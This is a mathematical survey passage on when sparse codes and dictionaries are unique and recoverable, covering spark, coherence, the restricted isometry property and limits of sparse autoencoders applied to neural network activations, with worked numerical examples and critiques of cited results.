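The spark can't exceed $M+1$, because any $M+1$ vectors in $M$ dimensions are dependent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. Codes with up to $k=M/2$ nonzero entries are then unique. The spark falls to its minimum of 2 if two atoms are parallel.

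Finding the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. According to a result cited in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), a TopK SAE with exactly $k$-sparse codes and no reconstruction error has a spark greater than $2k$, which would avoid the search. This follows only if the encoder returns $z$ from $Dz$ for every $k$-sparse $z$, including codes that never occur in the data. An SAE can reconstruct its data perfectly and still have a spark of 2 if its dictionary contains two copies of one atom and its encoder never uses one of them.

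### Coherence and L1 minimisation

Mutual coherence, which this section writes as $\mu$, is much easier to compute, because it involves only pairs of atoms. Let the atoms have length 1 and let $n$ be any non-zero vector with $Dn=0$. Taking the inner product of $Dn$ with atom $d_i$ gives

$$|n_i|=\Big|\sum_{j\neq i}n_j\,d_i\cdot d_j\Big|\le\mu\big(\|n\|_1-|n_i|\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad |n_i|\le\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\,\|n\|_1 .$$

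No entry can hold more than a share $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the L1 norm of $n$, so $n$ must have at least $1+1/\mu$ non-zero entries. The spark is therefore at least $1+1/\mu$, and $k$-sparse codes are unique if

$$k<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

For the three atoms in the plane, $\mu\approx0.71$ and the right-hand side is about 1.2, so the condition correctly allows only $k=1$. Wang and colleagues state that a weaker condition, $\mu(k-1)<1$, is sufficient for uniqueness. But the three atoms satisfy it at $k=2$, where codes are not unique, so an analyst should use the stricter condition.

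A sparse code can be unique and still be hard to find. Trying every set of 40 atoms from a dictionary of 4,096 would take more than $10^{96}$ attempts, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general. Minimising the L1 norm among all codes with $Dz=x$ is much easier because it is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently.

The bound on $|n_i|$ also shows when this substitute works. Any other code for the same activation has the form $z+n$. Adding $n$ can lower the L1 norm by at most the sum of $|n_i|$ over the active entries of $z$, and it raises the norm by the sum over the inactive entries. If $k$ satisfies the coherence condition, the active entries hold less than half of the L1 norm of $n$, so $z+n$ always has a larger L1 norm than $z$. Donoho and Elad (2003) proved this guarantee for general dictionaries in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries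 via ℓ1 minimization*.

The condition also guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the atom that best explains what remains of the activation, recovers the sparse code. Tropp's *Greed is Good* refines the condition using cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one atom and a given number of others. This helps when a few pairs of atoms are unusually close. If one pair has a cosine of 0.4 and all others have 0.01, the simple condition holds only up to $k=1$, while the refined one holds up to $k=11$.

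An L1 solver returns an answer whether or not the conditions hold. For the activation $(2,1)$ above, the three codes have L1 norms of 3, 2.41 and 3.83, so the solver returns the second even if the first is the true one.

### Noise

A unique code can still be impossible to recover from slightly inaccurate activations. Two unit-length atoms one degree apart are linearly independent, so exact data determines which one is active. But their endpoints are only 0.017 apart, and an error of half that size can make one look like the other. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) notes that recovery is unstable in general, and shows that it becomes stable when the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable.

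Suppose the activation contains an error of length at most $\eta$, and $\hat z$ is the sparsest code that reconstructs it to within $\eta$. Bruckstein and colleagues give the bound

$$\|\hat z-z\|_2^2\le\frac{4\eta^2}{1-\mu(2k-1)}$$

for every $k$ that meets the coherence condition. With $\mu=0.0325$ and $\eta=0.1$, the code can be off by at most 0.24 at $k=5$ but by 0.84 at $k=15$, although both codes are unique without noise. The corresponding bound for L1 minimisation requires codes about half as dense. Orthogonal matching pursuit is certain to find the right atoms only if the smallest active coefficient is large compared with the noise. At these values of $\mu$ and $\eta$, if the smallest coefficient is 0.2, there is no guarantee even for $k=1$.

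Real SAEs have errors much larger than 0.1. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) trained TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on CLIP image activations, and the SAEs explained 70% of the variance. The remaining error is $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$ times the typical distance of an activation from the mean. If we treat all of it as noise, the bound on $\|\hat z-z\|_2$ is 1.1 even for perpendicular atoms, which is too loose to be useful.

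### The restricted isometry property

Coherence looks at two atoms at a time. The restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns larger sets. The constant $\delta_s$ of a dictionary is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2\le\|Dz\|_2^2\le(1+\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

holds for every $s$-sparse code $z$. If $\delta_{2k}<1$, then $k$-sparse codes are unique, because the difference between two of them is $2k$-sparse and $D$ cannot shrink it to zero. If $\delta_{2k}<\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$, L1 minimisation recovers every $k$-sparse code, as Candès proved in 2008. The result is also stable. The error is at most a constant times the noise, plus a term that grows with how far the code is from being exactly $k$-sparse.

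The RIP is useful mainly because random dictionaries satisfy it with few dimensions. Candès, Romberg and Tao published the founding results in 2006, as did Donoho. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a version in which there is a dictionary of $N$ atoms in $M=O(k\log(N/k))$ dimensions from which L1 minimisation recovers every $k$-sparse code exactly. For fixed $k$, the number of dimensions therefore needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of atoms.

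For $k=40$ and 4,096 atoms, directly checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the RIP would require finding the most it stretches and shrinks codes on every set of 80 atoms, and there are about $10^{170}$ such sets. Sampling some of them can show that the property fails or how a typical set behaves (a later section covers such measurements on SAEs), but it can't rule out a violation in the sets not sampled.

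If two atoms have cosine $c$, the dictionary multiplies the squared length of the code $(1,-1)$ on them by $1-|c|$ when $c$ is positive, and that of $(1,1)$ by the same factor when $c$ is negative. A single pair with a cosine above 0.414 in absolute value therefore violates the 0.414 condition for every $k$. Such pairs are plausible in a trained network because, as Vompa notes, features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions.

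### A case with 768 dimensions

Consider a representation with $M=768$ dimensions, a dictionary of $N=4{,}096$ atoms, and $k=40$ active features per input. No dictionary of this size can have a coherence below the Welch bound,

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{M(N-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{3328}{768\times4095}}\approx0.0325 .$$

At that value, the limit $(1+1/\mu)/2$ is 15.9, so the coherence guarantee holds only up to $k=15$, even for an ideal dictionary. Cumulative coherence does not raise the limit, because all pairs of atoms in an ideal dictionary are equally close. Covering $k=40$ would require a coherence below $1/79$, which is impossible with 4,096 atoms in fewer than 2,474 dimensions.

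The RIP scaling gives a very different result. With natural logarithms, $k\log(N/k)=40\ln(102.4)\approx185$, well under 768. This estimate omits a constant factor, and the conclusion would change if that factor were above about 4.

| Condition, for $M=768$ and $N=4{,}096$ | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|
| Unique code, if the spark is at its maximum | 384 |
| Exact L1 recovery, from the lowest possible coherence | 15 |
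| Exact L1 recovery, from the coherence of a random dictionary (about 0.19) | 3 |
| Stable L1 recovery under noise, from the lowest possible coherence | 7 |
| $k\ln(N/k)\le M$, constant omitted | About 290 |

The coherence and RIP figures differ because the coherence argument uses only the largest cosine. It therefore has to cover the worst case, in which every pair of atoms is equally close and all the overlaps have the same sign. In the ideal dictionary, 40 overlaps of 0.0325 could add up to 1.30, more than an active feature of size 1 contributes. With random signs, they would typically add up to about $\sqrt{40}\times0.0325\approx0.21$.

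The RIP result covers every 40-sparse code, including the worst cases, provided the dictionary has the RIP. Almost all random dictionaries of sufficient dimension have this property. Training does not draw feature directions at random, so applying the figure of 185 to a network assumes that its dictionary behaves like a random one.

Bruckstein and colleagues compared the coherence guarantee with actual recovery on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for $k=1$, although codes are unique up to $k=50$. In 100 trials at each sparsity level, with randomly chosen codes, both L1 minimisation and orthogonal matching pursuit succeeded up to $k=26$. At $k=26$, the 100 dimensions were about 1.9 times $k\ln(N/k)$. The same ratio would put the requirement in the larger case at about 350 dimensions. The ratio isn't guaranteed to hold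 there, but 768 dimensions are probably more than enough for $k=40$ with a random dictionary.

### If the network reads features linearly

L1 minimisation is iterative, whereas a neuron in the next layer starts from a single weighted sum of the activations. Garg and colleagues therefore separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that the activations are a linear function of the features, $x=Dz$. The second is that each feature's value can be read linearly from the activations, so that each feature $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ with $|b_i\cdot x-z_i|<\varepsilon$ for every $k$-sparse code $z$ with entries between $-1$ and 1.

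The second claim needs many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, order $k^2\log N$ dimensions are enough and order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac Nk$ are necessary. To prove the upper bound, they take atoms whose pairwise cosines are all below $\varepsilon/k$ and use the atoms themselves as probes. The interference from $k$ active features is then below $\varepsilon$. Random atoms meet this cosine bound once $M$ is of order $k^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$.

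The lower bound holds for any choice of probes. The matrix of products $b_i\cdot d_j$ has rank at most $M$ and roughly 1s on its diagonal. Its off-diagonal entries can all be small only if its rank is large, so if $M$ is too small, some probe responds noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, and activating those $k$ features together pushes the reading past $\varepsilon$ even though the probe's own feature is absent.

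For $k=40$ and $N=4{,}096$, the expression in the lower bound is about 2,000, compared with 185 for L1 recovery. Setting the expression equal to 768 gives $k\approx21$, compared with 290 for L1 recovery. Both comparisons ignore constants, so they are useful mainly for showing the size of the gap.

If a network satisfies the second claim, its $k$-sparse codes are also unique to within $2\varepsilon$ in each entry, because two codes with the same activation give the same reading on every probe. The claim can hold even when coherence is high. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all atoms point in nearly the same direction because they share a large component. Probes that avoid this component still read every feature.

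Adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, does not reduce the required dimension by more than a constant factor. If the output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the weighted sum before the activation also separates them. Vompa concludes that the usual one-pass SAE encoders face the same limit. This follows directly for ReLU encoders, but the proof does not strictly cover TopK encoders, because they compare code entries with each other and their threshold therefore varies between inputs.

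Vompa also argues that the quadratic requirement is too pessimistic for typical inputs. If someone fixes the set of active features first and then draws the atoms at random, linear readings without noise are all accurate to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-p$, once

$$M\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{p}.$$

This grows in proportion to $k$, not $k^2$. It doesn't contradict the lower bound, because Garg and colleagues require a dictionary to work for every set of active features, and a dictionary can work for most sets but fail for a few.

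Even so, the constants matter in the 768-dimensional case. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a 5% chance of failure, $k=40$ needs about 3,840 dimensions, and 768 dimensions are enough only for $k=7$. For a rough calculation, suppose all active features have size 1. The interference in each reading is then approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40/768}\approx0.23$, so a threshold of 0.5 would let through about 58 of the 4,056 inactive features. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false detections to about four but misses about four of the 40 active features. An L1 solver with the same dictionary and no noise would probably recover the whole code.

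Some evidence suggests that interference affects language models themselves. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of several concepts and found that models failed more often on combinations of concepts whose directions were close. The pattern appeared in small models trained on simple commands, in questions that chain two facts, and in factual recall across languages. A perfect decoder working without noise would not be sensitive to how close the directions are. The evidence is correlational, though, and the directions came from averaged or high-variance activations, so they may not be the models' features.

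A network could overcome the limit on linear reading by refining its estimates over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, but we don't know whether trained language models do so. If they do, they may use features that a one-pass SAE encoder cannot read reliably.

Vompa tested iterative encoders on real activations by having an SAE repeatedly correct its code using the part of the activation not yet explained. On CLIP, 16 corrections raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the same change barely affected the explained variance and made the model's predictions worse when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. An encoder based on matching pursuit reduced this damage by more than half. These experiments measured reconstruction and prediction, not recovery of known features, but they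 suggest that an SAE's encoder can return a poor code even when the dictionary allows a better one.

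## When the dictionary itself can be recovered

In a trained network, both the dictionary $D$ and the code $z$ are unknown, and knowing that codes are unique for a given $D$ does not identify $D$. For example, a square invertible dictionary gives every activation exactly one code, and so does any rotation of that dictionary.

Interest in the joint problem grew out of work on images, such as Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 study, which fitted a sparse dictionary to patches of natural photographs. The atoms were small oriented stripes, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. This regularity suggests that the data determine the dictionary, but doesn't prove it. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) asked when any two sparse dictionaries that fit the same data must be the same except for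 the order and scale of their atoms.

Judging a dictionary by eye can be misleading. In one experiment, researchers compressed 16-by-16-pixel image patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix and then learned a dictionary for the compressed data. The atoms looked like noise, but the oriented stripes reappeared when the researchers correlated the code entries with the original patches, so the codes were right.

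### Atoms as intersections

If each activation contains only one feature, in varying amounts, the data lie on lines through the origin, and each line gives the direction of one atom. If each activation contains two features, the data lie on planes, and a single plane doesn't determine which two atoms span it. But if one feature sometimes occurs with a second and sometimes with a third, the two resulting planes intersect in the line through the first feature's atom.

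Hillar and Sommer extend this to $k$ active features. The data lie on $k$-dimensional subspaces, one for each set of $k$ atoms. Two subspaces whose sets differ in one atom intersect in $k-1$ dimensions, and intersecting further eventually leaves the lines spanned by individual atoms. This works if the spark of $D$ exceeds $2k$, the same condition that makes codes unique for a known dictionary.

The proof also has to show that a rival dictionary must use the same subspaces. If $k+1$ random activations share their $k$ active features, they are linearly dependent. Otherwise, they are almost never dependent. Suppose the data contain $k+1$ activations from each of the $\binom Nk$ possible sets of active features. A rival dictionary with $N$ atoms also has only $\binom Nk$ subspaces, and none can hold more than $k+1$ of the activations. Every rival subspace must therefore hold exactly $k+1$, all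 from the same true subspace.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had obtained the same sample count, $(k+1)\binom Nk$, in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (2006). Their theorem compares the true dictionary only with alternatives that also meet the spark condition and whose codes cover every set of $k$ atoms. Hillar and Sommer assume only that the alternative has $N$ atoms and $k$-sparse codes. This is a real gain because computing the spark of a learned dictionary is rarely feasible. They also construct a fixed list of $k\binom Nk^2$ codes that works for every dictionary with a large enough spark. Both papers allow overcomplete dictionaries.

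For $N=4{,}096$ and $k=40$, the smaller number is about $10^{98}$ activations. Every set of 40 features would have to occur, including combinations that no real text would produce.

These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer combinations can also be enough. If $N$ features are arranged in a ring and each input contains one feature and its neighbour, the data fill $N$ planes. Given enough samples, a rival dictionary needs at least two atoms in each plane. If there are four or more features and any four atoms are linearly independent, an atom can lie in at most two of the planes. The rival has only $N$ atoms, so each must lie where two planes meet, which is the direction of a true feature. A thousand features then need 1,000 different pairs instead of all 499,500.

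Even one spare atom weakens this guarantee. The rival can replace a true atom with two arbitrary directions, one in each of the planes that the atom belonged to. The other $N-1$ atoms are still correct. Analysts have to choose an SAE's width without knowing the number of features, so spare atoms are normal.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove results that cover this situation and allow for noise. They show that some or all of the true atoms are recoverable even if the dictionary violates the spark condition, the analyst overestimates its size, or the number of different sets of active features grows only polynomially. The only constraint on the recovered dictionary is an upper limit on its size. They also give a procedure that can confirm a proposed dictionary is unique to within a noise-dependent margin.

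### Features that always occur together

Even unlimited samples don't help if the features don't vary independently enough. Suppose two features always appear together, in amounts $a$ and $b$ that vary freely. Their contributions to the activation, $ad_1+bd_2$, fill a plane. Any two linearly independent vectors in that plane reproduce the data with two non-zero entries, exactly as the true atoms do. The axes can therefore again be rotated together within the plane, and each can also be turned separately.

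Other features don't remove this freedom if the pair still always occurs together. A third feature that occurs on only some inputs adds new subspaces, but each of them contains the whole plane, and so do their intersections. An atom can be isolated by intersection only if, for each other feature, some set includes the atom's feature without that other one. A feature that implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog", fails this test because every set that includes the first also includes the second, even if the second often occurs alone.

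Minimizing an L1 penalty still selects a set of axes, but they can be the wrong ones. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, the mean L1 is 1 on the true axes. After a 45-degree rotation, the L1 of each code is $\sqrt2\max(a,b)$, which averages about 0.94. The penalty is therefore lower on the wrong axes, and every training run might converge to them. If $a$ and $b$ are instead always in the same proportion, the two features contribute along a single direction and can't be distinguished from one feature using the data.

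### Square dictionaries need far fewer samples

The enormous sample sizes come from treating each set of active features separately. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) avoid this by following each feature across all inputs. They assume that the dictionary is square and invertible, that there is no noise, that each feature is active independently with the same probability, and that the active values are random and symmetric around zero.

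If $n$ activations are the columns of $X=DZ$, each row of $Z$ holds one feature's values on all $n$ inputs. Because $D$ is invertible, the rows of $X$ and the rows of $Z$ have the same weighted sums. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, about 10% of the entries in a row of $Z$ are non-zero. In a mixture of two rows, about 19% are non-zero, apart from the rare inputs on which the two features cancel. The sparsest weighted sums of the rows of $X$ are therefore the features themselves.

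Spielman and colleagues show that order $M\log M$ activations are enough to recover the dictionary, where $M$ is the number of dimensions, as long as the features are sparse enough. For 768 dimensions that is about 5,100, times an unknown constant. When features are very rare, a number of this order is also necessary, because every feature has to occur at least once.

They also turn the argument into an algorithm that solves a series of linear programs,

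$$\min_w\ \|w^\top X\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad r^\top w=1,$$

where $r$ is one activation or the sum of two. Let $b$ be the code of $r$ and write $v=D^\top w$. The program then minimises $\|v^\top Z\|_1$ subject to $b^\top v=1$. With enough data, $\|v^\top Z\|_1$ is roughly proportional to $\|v\|_1$, so the cheapest solution puts all the weight on the largest entry of $b$. Each program thus tends to return the feature that is most active in $r$. The algorithm repeats this for many choices of $r$ and keeps the sparsest independent results.

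The algorithm's guarantee has stricter conditions than the uniqueness guarantee. It requires order $M^2\log^2M$ activations, or about 26 million for $M=768$ dimensions, and at most order $\sqrt M\approx28$ active features per input. At order $\sqrt{M\log M}\approx71$ active features, algorithms of this kind fail with high probability.

None of this carries over directly to superposition. To isolate one feature as a weighted sum of the rows of $X$, we need a vector $w$ that is perpendicular to every other atom. In an overcomplete dictionary the other atoms usually span the whole space, so no such vector exists.

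### Finding the optimum

Even a unique best dictionary can be hard to find. Finding the sparsest codes is already NP-hard, and learning the dictionary adds a non-convex search. The harmless symmetries alone make the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Swapping the atoms of a two-atom dictionary gives another that fits equally well, but averaging the two dictionaries gives one with two identical atoms, which fits badly.

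In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that the L1 problem with non-negative codes becomes convex for very wide dictionaries, but $n$ activations may require $n(n+1)/2$ atoms, or about 500 billion for a million activations. Even in this convex form, checking whether a candidate satisfies one of the constraints is NP-hard.

*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) seeks a weaker guarantee, that the true dictionary and codes are a local minimum of the L1 norm among all pairs that reproduce the data. For a square dictionary with low enough coherence and random codes with Gaussian active values, this holds with high probability given order $M\log M$ activations. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) restates the requirement as order $M\log M/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability that a feature is active,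 and extends the local result to overcomplete dictionaries. For $M=768$ and $\rho=5\%$, $M\log M/\rho$ is about 100,000.

A search that starts close enough to a strict local minimum will find it, but other local minima may exist. In the earlier example of two features that sometimes occur together, L1 had local minima at both the true axes and the axes at 45 degrees.

| Result | Overcomplete? | Sufficient data | Conclusion |
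|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | Yes | $(k+1)\binom Nk$ activations | Unique among rivals that meet the same conditions |
| Hillar and Sommer | Yes | $(k+1)\binom Nk$ random activations | Unique among all rivals with $N$ atoms and $k$-sparse codes |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Yes | Polynomially many sets of active features can suffice | Some or all atoms, up to an error that depends on the noise |
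| Spielman and colleagues | No | Order $M\log M$ activations | Unique; order $M^2\log^2M$ for their algorithm |
| Gribonval and Schnass | Not for this sample size | Order $M\log M$ activations | The true dictionary is a local minimum |

SAEs also have bad local minima. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features that never occur together and an SAE that keeps only its largest code entry. The first entry responds equally to both features and decodes to $(1/2,1/2)$, while the second never activates. The squared errors on the two features sum to 1, while a correct SAE would have an error of 0. After any small change to the weights, the first entry is still larger on both features, so the decoder must fit two perpendicular directions with multiples of a single atom. This can't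 bring the total error below 1, so training stays at this minimum.

Tang and colleagues prove that similar points are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the code entries so that some entry responds to several features, there is a solution with that division and positive error. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce this error while the division stays the same. They describe these solutions as traps for gradient descent. That is correct for the two-feature example but doesn't follow in general, because training changes the encoder and decoder together, which may reduce the error.

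In their experiment on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, restarting inactive code entries after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss than ordinary training. This fits the idea that training gets stuck, but both runs stopped at 30,000 steps, so slow convergence could also explain the difference.

### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

The classical theorems compare all possible codes, but an SAE can produce only the codes its encoder computes in one pass. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder. (This is not the Cui who studied the bias of varimax.) They assume that the features are independent, identically distributed and non-negative, that no two atoms have a positive cosine similarity, and that each feature is zero with probability $S$. As $S$ approaches 1, using the true atoms as decoder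 columns becomes an optimal solution.

This works because almost every non-zero activation then contains only one feature. Projecting the activation onto that feature's atom gives the feature's value, and projecting it onto any other atom gives zero or a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two features are active, the SAE can return the wrong values. If the features have opposite directions and values of 1.0 and 0.8, only 0.2 remains in the activation, so the SAE returns 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

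Cui and colleagues also claim that this solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many code entries as there are features. Their proof reduces the problem to reconstructing each feature when it occurs alone, checks the case of two perpendicular features in two dimensions, and then asserts the result for every dictionary. It already fails for three perpendicular features. Take the atoms

$$\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(1,-1,1),\qquad \tfrac1{\sqrt2}(1,1,-1),\qquad \tfrac1{\sqrt2}(-1,1,1).$$

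For the input $(1,0,0)$, the encoder's readings are $1/\sqrt2$, $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$. The ReLU removes the third, and the decoder returns $\tfrac12(1,-1,1)+\tfrac12(1,1,-1)=(1,0,0)$. The other two features work the same way, so this SAE reconstructs every feature perfectly even though none of its dictionary directions matches a feature. It would reconstruct inputs with two active features incorrectly, but those inputs are negligible in the limit $S\to1$.

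The loss that Cui and colleagues analyse has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't rule out the false solution, which uses two code entries where one would do. Keeping only the largest entry of each code would rule it out. So would an L1 penalty, because with atoms of length 1, the false solution's codes have an L1 norm of about 1.73 instead of 1.

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They show that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature. A simple construction shows how this can happen in a ReLU SAE with twice as many code entries as dimensions. For any number $u$,

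$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u),$$

so the SAE can rotate the activation by any $R$, store the positive and negative parts of each coordinate separately, and reconstruct the activation exactly. In two dimensions this takes at most two non-zero entries. A TopK rule with $k=2$ therefore permits it, even if every input contains a single feature.

The analysis replaces the true loss with an approximation that considers each feature in isolation. It assumes $1-S\le1/N$, which means that inputs contain at most one active feature on average. When $1-S=1/N$, the bound on the approximation's error is no smaller than the largest squared error the SAE makes on any input. The bound becomes informative only when most inputs contain no active features.

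Tang and colleagues' benchmark is well outside this range. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and each feature is active 1% of the time, so an average input contains about ten. A TopK SAE with 16,000 entries still recovered 84.9% of the features, where a match required a similarity above 0.95. A ReLU SAE recovered none, and the average similarity of its best matches was 0.205. So extreme sparsity isn't necessary for good recovery on synthetic data, and the theorems don't explain why TopK succeeded and ReLU failed.

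### Language-model activations

Extreme sparsity, as these SAE theorems define it, is implausible for language models. It requires almost every input to have at most one active feature. If 40 of 4,096 features are active on a typical input, each feature is inactive 99% of the time, but the chance that an input has at most one active feature is still less than one in a thousand trillion if the features are independent. Cui and colleagues themselves allow 32 active entries per input when they train SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M.

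Their condition on the atoms is just as restrictive. In $M$ dimensions, at most $2M$ directions can have pairwise cosine similarities of zero or less, so a 768-dimensional representation could hold at most 1,536 features. The Pythia SAEs have 32 times as many atoms as dimensions, which is 16 times that limit. Features that occur together can also have similar directions, as Vompa points out, and the condition doesn't allow this.

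The classical theorems for overcomplete dictionaries tolerate 40 active features much better, and they don't require independence. But Hillar and Sommer's version needs exact reconstruction with exactly sparse codes, which Vompa's SAEs were far from achieving. Garfinkle and Hillar's results are the closest match, because they allow for noise, spare atoms and limited co-occurrence. However, their margin of error depends on the noise, and with reconstruction errors this large it would probably be too wide to identify individual atoms.

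Varied co-occurrence looks more realistic for many features. For example, both French and English text can be about cooking or law. Searching a learned code for entries that always activate together can miss features whose directions are undetermined, because an SAE with a spare atom can hide the co-occurrence. In the example of two features that always appear in varying amounts, adding an atom halfway between them lowers the mean L1 from 1 to about 0.80. Amounts of 0.7 and 0.5 then become a shared part along the new atom plus 0.2 of the first feature, so the entries for the two features never activate together even though both features are always present.

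## Recovering features from a trained network's activations

The uniqueness theorems assume data of the form $x=Dz$ with sparse codes $z$. To apply them to a trained network, an analyst needs a reason to think that its activations have this form, and a way to judge the recovered features when nobody knows the true ones. Klindt and colleagues try to provide both.

### The three-step argument

Suppose hidden variables $z$ generate each input through a nonlinear function $g$. One entry of $z$ might record whether a picture contains an elephant, and another whether it contains a ball. A network $f$ turns the picture into the activation $x=f(g(z))$. Klindt and colleagues start from a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which states that a classifier with the lowest possible loss represents the hidden variables up to a linear map. This means that $x=Dz$ for some matrix $D$, even though $f$ and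 $g$ are both nonlinear.

Sparse coding is supposed to undo this matrix. Compressed sensing can do this only if $D$ is known, so Klindt and colleagues propose alternating between finding sparse codes for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current codes. They rely on the uniqueness theorems to claim that the result matches the true features up to order and scale.

Interpretability then serves as a proxy, because nobody can compare the recovered features with the true ones. Klindt and colleagues assume an interpretability score between 0 and 1, where every true feature scores 1 and any mixture of true features scores less. A unit that responds only to elephants would score higher than one that responds to elephants and balls. Reordering the features leaves their average score unchanged, while almost any other linear map mixes them and lowers it. On this assumption,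 a high average is evidence that sparse coding found the right axes.

The link to compressed sensing is older than this argument. Elhage and colleagues pointed it out in 2022, when they described superposition as closely related to compressed sensing. Their toy network stores a feature vector $f$ as $h=Wf$ and reads it back as

$$\hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

With more features than dimensions, the columns of $W$ cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues expected them to be "almost orthonormal" in the sense of Candès and Tao, which is the idea behind the restricted isometry property. But the toy network recovers its features in a single pass, whereas the compressed-sensing guarantees apply to methods such as L1 minimisation, so compressed sensing is a closer analogy for how a network stores features than for how it recovers them.

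The two groups also mean different things by a true feature. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean a neuron in an imagined larger network that the real one imitates. Klindt and colleagues mean a variable that generates the data, but in response to doubts about such variables, they say their argument also works for properties extracted from the input, with everything else treated as noise. These definitions can pick out different features, since the imagined larger network may have no neuron for a variable that doesn't matter to the task.

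### Gaps between the steps

As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem behind $x=Dz$ doesn't cover superposition, because it assumes the representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. This matters because Zhou and Klindt later showed that having too few dimensions can make the best representation nonlinear. With too few dimensions, even a linear map could not be invertible on all of $\mathbb{R}^N$. Sparse coding needs only that no two sparse codes share an activation, but the theorem doesn't establish that either.

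The two halves of the argument also describe the hidden variables differently. In the theorem, they form clusters on a sphere, and almost every point drawn from such a cluster has no zero entries, whereas compressed sensing needs codes that are mostly zeros. Rescaling every sparse vector to length 1 would put it on the sphere, but the resulting distribution would still differ from the one in the theorem. The theorem also covers only the layer that feeds the classifier, while analysts often fit SAEs to layers in the middle of a language model.

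Some properties may not fit the form $x=Dz$. An object's orientation is an angle, which a network might represent as a circle in two dimensions. If an analyst places several atoms around the circle, each orientation can be coded sparsely using the two nearest atoms. But if all orientations are equally common, turning all the atoms by the same amount leaves the average L1 unchanged, so sparsity again leaves a rotation undetermined. Klindt and colleagues reply that linearity may hold only approximately in such cases, and that recovery still seems feasible given extensions of compressed sensing. That would help recover the orientation from the activation, but it wouldn't make one placement of the atoms more correct than another.

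Adding features can also lose information about which properties belong together. "A blue triangle and a red square" contains the same four properties as "a red triangle and a blue square", so a network that only adds four feature directions gives both the same activation. Klindt and colleagues list this binding problem as open. A network could avoid it with a separate feature for each combination, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 features instead of 20. The network might have enough dimensions for this, since the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features $N$, but the true features would no longer be the colours and shapes an analyst expects.

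The 2026 journal version keeps the three steps. Its abstract again states that networks trained for classification recover latent features up to linear mixing, without mentioning the condition on dimensions. Superposition meant that concepts are overlaid linearly in the 2025 abstract, but in the 2026 abstract it means that a system represents more concepts than it has neurons, a case the 2025 theorem leaves out. The 2026 abstract also specifies that the interpretability measures should rest on behavioural tasks, which the 2025 version already discussed.

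An analyst can treat linearity as an empirical assumption without relying on the theorem. The additivity of the elephant and ball pictures supports this assumption. So does an analogy in the same network, where subtracting the representation of a ball from that of a pink ball and adding that of an elephant gives roughly that of a pink elephant. But these are a few hand-picked examples, and they don't show how sparse the features are or how many there are.

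### What a one-pass encoder loses

Iterative sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. An SAE instead uses one fixed encoder for all activations, which is called amortisation. This takes much less computation, but in general the encoder can't return the best sparse code, even with a perfect dictionary.

The three unit vectors at 120 degrees show why. Suppose that features are non-negative and at most two are active. Any two codes for the same activation differ by a multiple of $(1,1,1)$, so minimising L1 over non-negative codes means subtracting $(1,1,1)$ until some entry reaches zero. The true code already has a zero entry, because at most two features are active, so this always recovers it.

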